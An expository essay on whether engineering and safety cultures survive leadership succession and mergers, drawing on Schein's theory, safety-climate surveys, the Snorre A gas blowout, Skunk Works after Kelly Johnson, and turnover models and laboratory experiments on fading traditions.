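# How engineering cultures survive or decay across leadership succession and mergers

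## What an engineering culture is and why successions and mergers test it

An engineering culture is the set of shared habits and assumptions by which an organisation's engineers decide what is good work, what counts as evidence and who may object. It matters most where a mistake can kill people or cause large-scale damage, as with aircraft, submarines, reactors, spacecraft, oil platforms and, lately, advanced AI systems. Some of these organisations have stayed careful for decades after their founders left, while others stopped being careful within a few years of a new chief executive or a merger. Researchers disagree about why.

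Suppose a test engineer at a company that makes valves for rocket engines sees a pressure reading that is within limits but has crept up over the last three tests. She refuses to sign the test report, and delivery slips by two weeks. Her manager complains, but nobody overrules her. Then the manager retires. A small test of whether the culture has survived is whether her refusal still stops the work under the next manager.

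### Schein's definition

Many writers on the subject start from Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group has developed while learning to cope with the problems of surviving in its surroundings and holding together as a group. The assumptions have worked well enough that members consider them valid and therefore teach them to newcomers as "the correct way to perceive, think, and feel" about such problems.

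This definition divides culture into three layers. Artifacts are the things a visitor can see, such as the signature box on the test report. Values are the reasons people give for them when asked. Assumptions are the deepest layer, and members have stopped noticing them. A value becomes an assumption when a practice that somebody argued for solves the problem so many times that nobody defends it anymore, because nobody sees it as a choice. Schein says you can recognize an assumption because people think you are ignorant or mad for questioning it. If the new manager proposes to ship the valves unsigned, the signature rests on an assumption if the engineers think he is joking, but on a value if they start discussing costs and benefits, since they could then be persuaded to drop it.

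The definition includes newcomers because, Schein argued, a group has not tested whether its members agree until it has had to decide what to teach new ones. When a firm is still run by its first team, it is hard to tell from outside whether it has a culture or just a few like-minded founders. Schein expected a culture to be stronger where the founders held firm assumptions and imposed them, membership was stable, and members had been through a lot together.

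How long a habit lasts also depends on how the group learned it. People repeat a solution to a practical problem until it stops working, but they repeat a habit that wards off anxiety more or less indefinitely, because nobody wants to find out whether the danger is still there. The test engineer's veto could be either kind. If the company adopted it after a valve burst and killed a technician, people may keep it for a generation out of fear. If somebody introduced it to cut warranty claims, a new manager can point out that claims are now low and ask what the step is for.

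### Safety culture, and what surveys measure

Schein later used "engineering culture" in another sense in *Three Cultures of Management*, to mean the outlook of engineers as a worldwide occupation. He described them as people who would rather design human operators out of a system than rely on them. The habits of one firm's engineers are more specific, and two firms that hire from the same universities can have quite different ones.

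Safety culture is the part of an engineering culture that governs how people notice, report and act on hazards. The term came into use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and definitions have multiplied since. The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), a chapter in a US study of aviation hazards, reduces them to the priority an organisation gives to safety. A company can be strong on engineering but have a weak safety culture. For example, engineers who pride themselves on hard evidence may tell the test engineer that a reading within limits is a pass, and that a hunch about a trend doesn't justify delaying a delivery.

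It helps to define culture narrowly. If "culture" already includes reporting lines and pay, the claim that reporting lines preserve a culture is true by definition and nobody can test it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins takes a stricter view in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, arguing that culture is what a group collectively does and that the word is usually better for describing a group's behaviour than for explaining an individual's. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a paper on Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who write "poor culture" in an accident report may stop looking for causes too soon.

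Most organisations that want to measure their safety culture send staff a questionnaire, but the answers show what researchers call safety climate, which is what employees currently believe about the priority of safety. The *Safety Culture* chapter of a 2016 National Academies study of offshore oil and gas reports that senior executives consistently rate the culture as stronger than middle managers and front-line staff do. The results also depend on who responds. When the safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own employees in 2023, officials concluded that staff felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. But only 37 per cent had replied, compared with 70 per cent or more in similar surveys at the US nuclear regulator, and employees who are afraid to speak up may be less likely to respond.

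It is also unclear what the answers mean. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, reviewed the published questionnaires and found that items about management accounted for most of the variation. Staff seldom see what senior managers do, so they probably answer from a general feeling about them. Guldenmund compares this to an American poll in which people gave opinions on a bill before Congress that they had barely heard of, and those opinions tracked their view of the government's economic record. He calls the link between such scores and safety outcomes "far from convincing". The National Academies' offshore study is more favourable, citing several meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) that tie better scores to safer behaviour and fewer accidents and injuries. Part of the difference may be that minor injuries are common enough for researchers to find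 correlations, while disasters are too rare.

In 2013 a helicopter squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force completed a safety culture survey, and within weeks one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compares the survey with the accident investigation. In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents chose the most favourable description of how crews judge when to bend a rule, but the investigators blamed the accident partly on the crew departing from rules and procedures without good reason. One accident and 31 replies from a squadron of 76 are too little evidence for the claim in the paper's title, and the survey and investigation agreed about crew members' authority to act on their own judgement of safety. Still, a good score gave little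 protection. In the valve company, a survey could show that everyone believes in the test engineer's veto without showing whether the veto would hold when the engineer used it.

### What a succession changes and what a merger adds

A new manager rarely abolishes a practice like the veto, but now decides who is selected, promoted and rewarded. The manager can praise the test engineer in public and give the next promotion to a colleague who signs. According to the National Academies, staff judge the priority of safety by what managers do when it conflicts with production, regardless of the written policy. After a promotion or two, the veto may remain in the rules, but staff may no longer want to use it.

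Successors also tend to differ from founders. Schein thought that founders could often keep a broad view of the business, while executives who had climbed the ranks came to see it mainly through its finances, partly because they ran it from a distance and partly because they took their idea of good practice from other chief executives. He wrote that his field was full of new programmes that "did not survive executive succession", but he gives no count and his examples are anecdotes. In one of them, a practice ended even though it was working. A development team at a large car company learned to report design problems as soon as they appeared, instead of following the custom of waiting until they had a solution. Senior managers saw problems piling up and decided that the team was out of control. The team finished well ahead of schedule and at lower cost. Management credited its own firmness,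 disbanded the team, and later encouraged several members to retire early.

A merger does all this at once and also brings together two groups that each regard their own way of working as simply correct. There are new owners and a new top team, which may come mostly from one side. Jobs also overlap, so there may be two heads of testing, for example, but only one post.

*Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) traces how the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A changed operators twice between 1999 and 2003. Saga Petroleum designed and built the platform with Esso and ran it for eight years. In 1999 two rivals, Norsk Hydro and Statoil, bought Saga together. Hydro ran the platform first and handed it to Statoil in 2003. Most of the operations staff moved with the platform and had three employers within four years. Well records moved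 offices twice, and some may have gone missing. Hydro had a financial reason to cut running costs before the handover, and Statoil accepted the platform without an independent review of its technical condition.

In 2004 Statoil planned work on a well with a history of damage, and changed drilling contractors during the planning. The new contract paid for uptime, so the contractor, like the operator, stood to lose if work stopped. Planners changed the order of the work and postponed the risk meeting to 19 November. When the rig became available two days early, work began on the 19th and the meeting never took place. Gas later broke out through the seabed and engulfed the platform, and only luck kept it from igniting.

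Some of the offshore crew had worked on that well in the 1990s and knew there was a hole in its steel casing, but the onshore planners hardly involved them. Employees made critical remarks about control of the well, and the people in charge suppressed them. Yet the crew members who stayed aboard brought the well back under control, helped by years of familiarity with the platform and by trust in one another. A good deal of skill had survived two changes of employer, but the skilled people had no way to stop the job.

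### Six views of what carries a culture

Explanations of why a culture lasts or fades fall roughly into six groups, which differ most usefully in their predictions of what happens when a founder leaves.

The oldest view is that staff learn what matters from what the person at the top attends to and rewards, so the test engineer's veto lasts only if the successor shares the founder's convictions. A rival view holds that the culture resides in the skill of experienced engineers and in what they teach their juniors. On that view, the founder's retirement matters little, and the main danger is a round of layoffs or a merger that scatters the test department.

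Others think a culture depends on rules and reporting lines more than on leaders or colleagues. Hopkins argues that cultures depend on the structures an organisation sets up. Much of the writing on high-reliability organisations also deals with these structures. Such organisations run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. On this view, the test engineer's veto should outlast the founder if the engineer reports to someone who has no schedule to meet, and should fail once a successor changes that reporting line.

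Two more views place the cause outside the engineering department. The first is that ownership and pay determine whether the culture survives. A founder with a controlling stake can tolerate a late delivery, but when control passes to people who want quicker returns, the veto weakens, whoever is in charge. The second is that an expert customer sustains the culture. A buyer with enough engineers of its own to ask why the pressure reading crept up can hold a supplier to its standards through any number of chief executives, as long as the buyer keeps those engineers.

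The last view is that standards slip by default. The National Academies observe that production problems are urgent, while safety is a chronic concern. Attention and money therefore shift towards production unless somebody keeps redirecting them to safety. On this view, the founder's departure has no immediate effect. The decline is gradual, may have begun under the founder, and is fastest when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

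More than one of these can be true of the same company. Telling them apart requires cases in which only one thing changed, and those are rare.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Accidents are rare, which makes them hard to study. Suppose the valve company has a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year and a new manager's habits raise it to 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster falls from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, so a manager who has made the company five times as dangerous will still, more likely than not, retire with a clean record and a reputation for efficiency.

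The cases that reach print are also a skewed sample. Hopkins, in *Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety*, lists three ways to study a culture: surveys, long immersion in the organisation, and the material that inquiries gather after major accidents. Inquiries produce sworn testimony and internal memos that no visiting researcher would see, but they happen only after something has gone badly wrong, so they miss companies that overruled a test engineer and had no accident. The sample of admired organisations is skewed too, because writers choose them for their good records, and any good record is partly luck.

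Hindsight can also distort accounts of accidents. The cancelled risk meeting on Snorre A looks damning, but to judge its significance we would need to know how many such meetings oil companies cancelled that year before jobs that went smoothly. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues admit that they could not tell whether hindsight had biased the accident report they relied on.

Snorre A also shows how many things tend to change together. Within about five years the platform had new owners, new employers, a new drilling contractor and new cost targets, after more than a decade of low oil prices. The same events can therefore support explanations that blame leaders, owners or broken-up working relationships. Years before the takeover, Saga had found the casing damaged and covered the holes with a liner instead of replacing it, so the case does not simply contrast a careful builder with careless buyers.

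### What would count as survival

A workable test of whether an engineering culture has survived is whether the same objections still stop work after the people who began the practice have gone. An engineer who could once halt a delivery over a drifting reading, but can now do so only over a failed test, has lost most of her veto even if the written rules haven't changed. Her objection doesn't count as stopping work if the manager thanks her, files the concern and ships the valve anyway. The founder's protégés must also have gone, since people who remember the founder may keep a habit up for years out of loyalty.

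This kind of evidence comes more from records than from questionnaires. Records can show how often someone halted work, who overruled them and why, and what happened to the objectors' careers. The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, a guide for the offshore industry, recommends combining documents, interviews, observation and surveys, because each misses something. A year without a halt could mean that the work was excellent or that staff were afraid to stop it, and only talking to people will show which.

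A practice can persist without showing that the culture behind it has survived, since Schein points out that habits formed out of anxiety outlast their causes. For example, everyone may keep giving a required signature without thinking about it. The evidence is much stronger when an engineer who never met the founder objects to a fault in a product the founder never saw, and the company delays delivery.

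## The view that leaders carry the culture: Skunk Works after Kelly Johnson

People who believe that leaders carry a culture often cite Skunk Works, the secretive aircraft design unit that Clarence "Kelly" Johnson founded inside Lockheed in 1943. Johnson ran it for more than thirty years and picked his successor, Ben Rich, who built the first stealth combat aircraft despite Johnson's doubts.

### How a leader's habits spread

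Schein listed five main ways leaders pass on their assumptions: what they pay attention to and measure, how they react in a crisis, the example they set, what they reward, and whom they hire, promote and get rid of. He put written creeds and charters in a second group that reinforces those assumptions, along with organisation charts, procedures, buildings and company legends.

Schein (1983), in *The Role of the Founder in the Creation of Organizational Culture*, described a manufacturer whose founder forgave managers for going over budget, but not for keeping quiet about it. He publicly scolded managers who kept quiet, even when another department had caused the problem. Managers learned that he would not excuse ignorance of bad results. A memo would have taught this less well, because companies tend to describe everything as important in their documents.

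Schein observed that founders, as owners, can also insist on a practice that makes little financial sense in the short run, whereas hired managers have to justify it. At the valve company, a successor who agreed completely with the founder might still have to defend a two-week delay to the board.

A founder's early choices can have a lasting effect on how an organisation hires, organises and controls its staff, which researchers call founder imprinting. Much of this happens through selection, as the founder hires people who fit, those who don't fit leave, and those who stay hire the next group. This complicates the view that leaders carry the culture, because the better a founder has established it, the less the next leader should matter.

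### What happened when Silicon Valley firms changed leaders

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies allows a statistical test of the view that leaders carry the culture. Starting in 1994, its researchers studied young Silicon Valley firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors, and medical and biological technology. The firms had at least 10 employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than 10 years old. The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with an organisational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive whether they had one now. They coded the answers by what tied employees to the firm, how it chose them and how it controlled their work. The answers clustered in five of the 36 possible combinations.

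| Employment model | What keeps staff | Whom the firm hires | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills for the task at hand | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills for a set role | Formal procedures |
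| Autocracy | Pay | People with the skills for the task at hand | The boss, directly |

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) attributed the engineering model to 34 per cent of founders, more than any other model. The name refers to how Silicon Valley start-ups usually employed people, so a firm could follow the model and still be careless about testing.

The project found good evidence of imprinting. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) used the first 100 firms to trace how founders' models shaped later personnel management. The team then found that a founder's original model, but not the current chief executive's, predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later.

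*Labor Pains* uses annual staff turnover figures from 101 firms, where turnover averaged 13 per cent. Turnover was higher where the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's. The simplest equation in the paper implies that a firm that kept the founder's model would lose about 7 per cent of its staff in a year, and a firm that had changed all three elements of it about 21 per cent. Baron and colleagues put the gap at only about four percentage points, but their equation predicts the square root of the turnover rate, and they squared only the effect of the changes instead of each firm's full predicted value.

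Turnover was also higher at firms that replaced their chief executive, but more than half of that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for changes of model, and the rest was no longer statistically significant. Long-serving staff seem to have been the most likely to leave. The researchers had no records of who left, but firms that had changed their model had more new recruits and fewer veterans than their overall turnover would explain.

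Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the firms until June 2001. Of 154 firms, 28 failed, meaning that they closed, vanished or were sold in distress. Changing the founder's employment model roughly tripled the risk of failure. Hiring an outside chief executive while keeping the model made no appreciable difference. The departure of a founder who had been chief executive did not raise the risk either, apart from the effect of any change of model that came with it.

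On these figures, a firm can replace its founder safely if it keeps the founder's model. But only 18 firms hired an outsider and kept the model, and the estimate for them is very imprecise, compatible with anything from a large fall in the risk of failure to a fourfold rise. New leaders also decide whether the model changes. In the turnover study, 57 per cent of the firms still under a founder had kept the model intact, compared with 23 per cent of those under someone else. Succession may therefore harm a firm through the changes the successor makes, as the leadership view would predict.

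Founders can do this damage too. Turnover after a change of model was, if anything, higher when the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees had an unwritten bargain with that person, and resented the change more when the first chief executive, rather than a successor, broke the bargain.

It is less clear that changing the model caused the failures. Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that firms often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and interviews with founders and executives pointed to pressure from investors during cash shortages. A firm in that position is already more likely to fail. Hannan and colleagues allowed for revenue and venture capital, but those figures could easily miss a cash crisis. The outcomes are also commercial, and a start-up can keep its staff and go public with a product that nobody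 has tested properly. The project therefore supports imprinting in general but leaves open whether careful habits last in the same way.

### What Johnson's rules required

Skunk Works began when the US Army wanted a jet fighter quickly. Lockheed's factories were full, and its chairman, Robert Gross, doubted that the project would lead to anything, but he let the 33-year-old Johnson find his own engineers and workspace. Johnson recruited 22 engineers he had worked with before, housed them under a circus tent, and delivered the aircraft, the XP-80, in 143 days. He later wrote down his methods as 14 rules.

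The first rule in Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* gives the manager "practically complete control" of the programme and requires him to report to a division president or higher. An engineer with a problem could get a yes or no on the spot. Another rule restricts the number of people on a project "in an almost vicious manner", to 10–25 per cent of the usual number. With so few people, everyone could follow the whole design, and machinists could point out early that a part would be hard to make.

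Johnson wanted the customer's project office to be small as well. Only six people from the military worked on the XP-80, so Lockheed had few officials to persuade when it wanted a change. Johnson kept reports to a minimum but insisted on a thorough record of important work.

Johnson pushed basic inspections back to subcontractors and discouraged Lockheed from repeating them. He held that the contractor must fly its own aircraft in the early stages of testing, because designers who don't test soon lose the ability to design. He also recommended that each specification list the military requirements the unit did not intend to meet and explain why. This is a useful safeguard, because engineers are less likely to depart from standards out of habit if they have to declare and defend each departure in advance.

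Together, the rules removed many of the checks that other organisations rely on and left much to the manager's judgement, so a lot depended on how Johnson behaved. Rich (1995), in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, recalled that Johnson allowed mistakes but expected to hear of them immediately, with a proposed fix. Several times he handed development contracts back to the Department of Defense because early work showed that the aircraft would not be effective. He also had a standing bet of 25 cents with anyone who disagreed with him. He seldom lost, which may have discouraged some people, but the bet let a junior engineer contradict him on a technical point without being insubordinate.

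These are examples of Schein's mechanisms, and little of this is in the 14 rules, which may be one reason the rules did not transfer well elsewhere. The essay *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works* quotes Johnson's autobiography, in which he complained that he had explained his principles for years and that others had "very seldom" followed them.

His complaint suggests that publishing the rules was not enough, but it doesn't show that the rules fail when people apply them. In Johnson's view, most companies wanted the results but would not give one person the authority. If so, they never tried the first rule, and the others make much less sense without it. A small team with few reports and little duplicate inspection is reasonable if its manager knows every part of the aircraft and can decide at once. If the manager has to refer decisions to a committee, the team loses the checks and still has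 to wait.

### The handover to Ben Rich

Johnson planned his succession years ahead. According to Lockheed Martin's *Ben Rich* (2020), Rich told Johnson in 1972 that a rival manufacturer had offered him a job. Johnson replied that he would retire in three years and recommend Rich as his successor. Rich stayed and took over in 1975.

By then he had spent about two decades in the unit. He had designed the air intakes of the U-2 spy plane, which had to gather enough air for the engine at 70,000 feet. He had also worked on the propulsion of the SR-71 Blackbird, which flew at more than three times the speed of sound. Johnson had taken him along to meetings with military officials, so the customers knew him.

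Rich's temperament was very different from Johnson's. In the tribute *Ben Rich*, Hawkins, who was Rich's boss at the time of the handover, called Johnson "a technical one-man show" who was intolerant of average performance. Rich was "the antithesis of this". He delegated completely, took suggestions readily and praised small contributions. He was also a keen salesman. Yet he kept the small teams, the manager's authority and the habit of settling arguments with a test.

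Schein thought a founder's culture could probably change only through "hybrids", insiders who keep its core assumptions and add new ones from their own experience. He expected outsiders to give up in frustration or be forced out. Rich fits the description of a hybrid well, and his case suggests that a successor needs the founder's standards of evidence more than his manner.

The stealth aircraft tested those standards. In the mid-1970s Denys Overholser, a 36-year-old mathematician and radar specialist in the unit, came across a paper by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev. He saw that it could be used to calculate how much radar energy a shape made of flat surfaces would reflect. He and a colleague wrote a program to do this and arrived at a faceted aircraft that looked as if it could barely fly. Many of the unit's veterans hated it, and it became known as the "Hopeless Diamond".

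Johnson, who had stayed on as a senior adviser, called the calculations "theoretical claptrap" and bet Rich a quarter against them. When a wooden model proved almost invisible to radar, he paid Rich and told him not to spend the quarter until the aircraft flew. It did fly, with computers constantly correcting for its unstable shape, and the design led to the F-117 stealth aircraft.

This is good evidence that something more than obedience to Johnson had survived, since Skunk Works had accepted a measurement over the founder's opinion while he was still there. But Rich was Johnson's protégé, and most of the staff had learned their work under Johnson. The case also concerns permission to try a bold idea, not whether an engineer could have stopped a delivery over a drifting pressure reading, which the published accounts cover much less.

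Most of those accounts come from Johnson, Rich, their colleagues and their employer, and they differ even on simple facts. Rich wrote that the XP-80 was 37 days early, while Lockheed Martin's *The Skunk Works® Legacy* gives the figure as seven. The aircraft existed and performed remarkably, but stories about how the unit handled disagreement tend to come from people who won the argument or admired those who did.

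### After Rich

Rich retired in 1991. His successor, Sherman Mullin, had managed the F-117 programme, so the unit again had a leader who knew how it worked. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and the combined company kept Skunk Works as a distinct unit. Some later heads had made their careers elsewhere. Alton Romig came from Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, and Jeff Babione had run Lockheed Martin's much larger F-35 fighter programme.

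Lockheed Martin says that Johnson's rules are still in use, and cites the unit's small teams and streamlined processes. Schein considers a written creed weak evidence of a culture. Later versions of the rules also often replace "military" with "customer", according to *Kelly Johnson's Rules*, a page on an aviation history site.

The public record since the merger is mixed. In 1996 NASA chose Skunk Works to build the X-33, an unmanned test vehicle for a reusable spaceplane. Its composite hydrogen tank failed in a ground test in 1999, and NASA cancelled the project in 2001 after spending about $900 million without a flight. The X-59, a supersonic research aircraft designed to make a quiet thump instead of a sonic boom, first flew in October 2025, about four years later than NASA originally planned. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a secret programme in its aeronautics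 division, which includes Skunk Works. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to say what went wrong or who was responsible.

These setbacks don't prove decline. Experimental projects fail under good management too, and it is better for a tank to burst on the ground than in flight. Johnson's unit also had projects that led nowhere. In the 1950s Rich developed a working hydrogen fuel system for a supersonic spy plane, but the programme ended because supplying liquid hydrogen to remote bases would have cost too much. A better comparison is how soon engineers recognised trouble, and whether anyone offered to hand the contract back, as Johnson had done. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the secret programme. The record casts doubt on the company's picture of an unbroken tradition of solving hard problems quickly and affordably, but it doesn't show when or why the tradition weakened, if it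 did.

### Whether Skunk Works had a safety culture

Skunk Works aircraft were dangerous to fly. Lockheed's chief test pilot, Milo Burcham, died in an early P-80 in 1944. Accidents destroyed 12 of the 32 SR-71s but killed only one crew member. Both small prototypes that came before the F-117 crashed during testing, but their pilots survived.

The number of aircraft lost is weak evidence of how much care went into the design. These aircraft flew higher or faster than almost anything before them, or had shapes that no aerodynamicist would have chosen, and Air Force crews did most of the flying in the SR-71. A fair test would compare their losses with those of other aircraft at the limits of what was possible, but very few such aircraft existed.

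The engineers also deliberately accepted thin margins. To get the U-2 to 70,000 feet, they made its skin so light that a worker dented it by bumping it with a toolbox, and they attached the tail with three bolts. Rich wondered whether it was too fragile to fly. It proved tougher than its designers or pilots had expected, which suggests they may not have understood the margin well beforehand. Johnson's stated approach was to fit the system to the degree of risk. That can be sound engineering when the alternative is sending crews over the Soviet Union within reach of air defences, but it is a poor guide to running an airline or a reactor.

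Some of Johnson's habits belong to a safety culture, especially his demand to hear of mistakes at once, but Skunk Works lacked a separate person with the power to say no. The first rule gives the manager responsible for cost and schedule the final decision on technical risk too, and the rules on secrecy and small customer offices limit how many outsiders could notice a bad decision. The unit therefore depends heavily on the manager's judgement. That may have been a reasonable risk under Johnson or Rich, but nothing in the rules protects the unit from a worse manager with the same authority.

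### Heir, protected unit or customer

Johnson had groomed Rich as his successor, which helps explain why the 1975 handover went well. It explains less about the decades since, when heads changed more often and some came from outside. Even in 1975, Rich inherited a team that had long worked together, and their skill would have made almost any sensible successor look good. But Rich wrote that many of them had turned down promotions elsewhere in Lockheed to stay with Johnson, so Johnson had helped hold the team together.

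Johnson became chief engineer of all of Lockheed in 1952. If a strong leader were enough, some of the Skunk Works spirit should have spread to the rest of the company. Yet Rich, who worked in the main company in the early 1950s, found it "very regimented and bureaucratic" and thought of leaving to run his father-in-law's bakery and delicatessen. Johnson had influence over both places, but he controlled the staff, the purchasing and the daily decisions only in Skunk Works. Separation from the parent company therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. It can't be the whole explanation, since Johnson thought that many companies had set up their own "skunk works" without getting similar results.

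A steady customer also mattered. The Air Force rejected the U-2 as too optimistic, but the unit was able to build it because the CIA took the lead in funding it and trusted Johnson to deliver. Johnson acknowledged that much of what he achieved depended on authority the military and Lockheed had given him.

Late in his career, Johnson feared that this authority was disappearing. He wrote that committees and conferences were eroding it "from within and without", and that even Skunk Works might one day be unable to follow its own rules. Even a successor who shared all his convictions could be unable to act on them if the company or the customer took back the power to decide.

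## The view that the workforce carries the culture: turnover, lost skills and merged teams

When Ben Rich took over Skunk Works in 1975, most of his engineers had learned their work under Kelly Johnson, and they carried on much as before. On the view that the workforce carries the culture, these engineers mattered more than the choice of Rich to lead them. New engineers learn what is normal from the people they sit beside, and most of them rarely meet the chief executive.

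At the valve company, no manual lists every way a pressure reading can look wrong while staying within limits. A newcomer learns to recognize such readings by watching an older colleague pause over one, pull out the results of the last three tests and refuse to sign. He also sees whether the rest of the test department backs her up, and whether she suffers for it later. After a year or two he does the same, and newer colleagues learn by watching him.

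If habits spread this way, a culture depends on the ratio of teachers to learners. A newcomer who joins nine experienced testers will probably pick up their ways or leave, while nine newcomers under one experienced tester will mostly learn from each other.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose a fraction q of the staff leaves every year and headcount grows at a rate g. After one year, a fraction 1 − q of the original staff remains in a workforce 1 + g times as large, so they make up (1 − q)/(1 + g) of it. After t years, their share is ((1 − q)/(1 + g))^t if everyone is equally likely to leave.

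| Annual attrition | Annual growth | Experienced colleagues per newcomer | Original staff after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 19 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 9 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 0% | 4 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 56% | 24% | 6% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.8 | 20% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Fast growth shrinks the original staff's share of a workforce much more than ordinary turnover does. At 10 per cent annual attrition and no growth, the original staff still make up about 35 per cent of the workforce after ten years. If headcount also doubles every year, as it has at some AI companies, they make up about 20 per cent after two years, and people hired in the past twelve months outnumber everyone else.

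In practice, new recruits tend to quit sooner than veterans, which keeps the original staff's share higher than the formula implies. Early-retirement schemes lower that share by encouraging veterans to leave, so a company can lose a lot of experience through a modest cut in headcount, as critics say Boeing did.

A habit can also last longer than the share of original staff suggests, because newcomers learn it too. Suppose each newcomer picks up a fraction k of the habit from colleagues and then stays at that level. If newcomers make up a fraction h of the workforce each year, the average strength of the habit is multiplied by 1 − h(1 − k) each year. With 10 per cent newcomers who each pick up 90 per cent of the habit, it keeps about 90 per cent of its original strength after ten years, even though two thirds of the original staff have gone. If they pick up only half, it keeps about 60 per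 cent.

Growth weakens the habit in two ways. When headcount doubles every year, 55 per cent of the staff are new each year, and they probably learn less because experienced colleagues have less time for each of them. If newcomers pick up the habit half as strongly as existing staff, it falls to about 53 per cent of its original strength in two years and 20 per cent in five.

MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, give an example from the US Army. Before the Second World War, enlisted men addressed officers in the third person: "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" The old soldiers taught this to the first conscripts with some success, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did it. The custom faded partly because so many recruits arrived, and partly because it seemed odd to civilians who had no such forms of address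 at home and who had a better chance than earlier recruits of becoming officers. So how much newcomers pick up depends on the habit as well as on the number of people teaching it.

### Traditions in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested this by starting a tradition in a small group and then replacing the members one at a time. Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition*, used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who call out their guesses of how far it moved tend to settle on similar distances. Left to themselves, the participants guessed about 4 inches. The experimenters planted accomplices who posed as participants and said 15 or 16 inches.

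The groups had two to four members, including one to three confederates at the start. After each round of guesses, which the researchers called a generation, a newcomer replaced one member, until all the confederates had gone. Jacobs and Campbell expected that their strongest version, with three confederates in a group of four, might create a tradition that never faded. That tradition lasted a few generations after the last confederate left, but in every version the guesses fell back sharply towards the untaught level. Each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people who had taught him, and the small differences added up.

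The number of confederates made little clear difference, which is a difficulty for a theory that depends on the ratio of teachers to learners. MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the tradition itself was the problem. People watching the light do not naturally give answers within an inch of each other, and 15 inches was far from what they thought they saw.

They therefore ran the experiment again with male high-school students in groups of four. In some groups, three confederates gave estimates centred on 12 inches, ranging from 9 to 15. In others, the estimates centred on 18 inches and ranged from 15 to 21. Every member called out 30 estimates per generation, and then a newcomer replaced one member. The last confederate left after the third generation, and the groups carried on for eight more.

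| Generation after the last confederate left | Taught 12 inches: estimates within the taught range | Average estimate | Taught 18 inches: estimates within the taught range | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 11.2 in | 63% | 15.9 in |
| 2 | 83% | 10.6 in | 28% | 13.1 in |
| 4 | 72% | 9.9 in | 5% | 8.2 in |
| 6 | 37% | 8.2 in | 1% | 7.0 in |
| 8 | 27% | 7.3 in | 2% | 6.5 in |

Estimates in groups without confederates averaged about 4 to 6 inches throughout. By the fourth generation in the table, no participant had sat with a confederate, yet 72 per cent of estimates in the 12-inch groups were still within the taught range. In the 18-inch groups, the tradition had almost vanished.

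MacNeil and Sherif concluded that a norm fades faster the more arbitrary it is, meaning the further it is from what the group would settle on by itself under present conditions. Each version had only two groups, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the 12-inch and 18-inch groups is large. The contrast with Jacobs and Campbell is less certain, because MacNeil and Sherif also used a bigger room, and it is easier to stay within a range of several inches than within one inch.

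Weick and Gilfillan's *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture* (1971) compared easy and complicated traditions in groups whose members were gradually replaced. Three players who could not talk to each other each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced the players one by one over 11 generations. By the fourth generation, the groups with the complicated procedure had switched to something easier, even though, by MacNeil and Sherif's account, the experimenters taught each newcomer the group's procedure. The groups with the easy procedure kept it to the end, although others would have been just as easy.

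This is the most worrying result for anyone who runs a test department. Careful procedures usually take more effort than careless ones, and both seem to work equally well for long periods.

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, returned to the light in the dark room but varied what people believed about the setting. Some participants thought they were making guesses alongside another person. Others were told that they belonged to an organisation, and some of these were also told that the person giving the exaggerated estimates held the office of "Light Operator". Participants adopted the estimates most fully, and kept to them best, when they came from an office-holder, even though no rewards or punishments were involved. Scott (1987), in *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory*, quotes Zucker's explanation that people see the acts of an office-holder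 as "highly objectified and exterior", meaning that they take them as facts about how things are done rather than as one person's opinion.

Zucker's result complicates the workforce view, since a title made a difference even though the teaching still passed from person to person. The title helped to preserve a mistake, because the light had never moved.

### A model of hiring, teaching and leaving

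Laboratory groups replace one person at a time and never grow. Harrison and Carroll used a computer simulation to study more realistic patterns, first in *Keeping the Faith* (1991) and later in a book. Each simulated employee has a score for how well he or she fits the culture that management wants. Three processes then change the average:

- Hiring brings in people whose scores depend on how carefully the firm selects them.
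- Socialisation moves scores over time, as managers and colleagues influence each employee.
- Turnover removes people, and those who fit badly are more likely to go.

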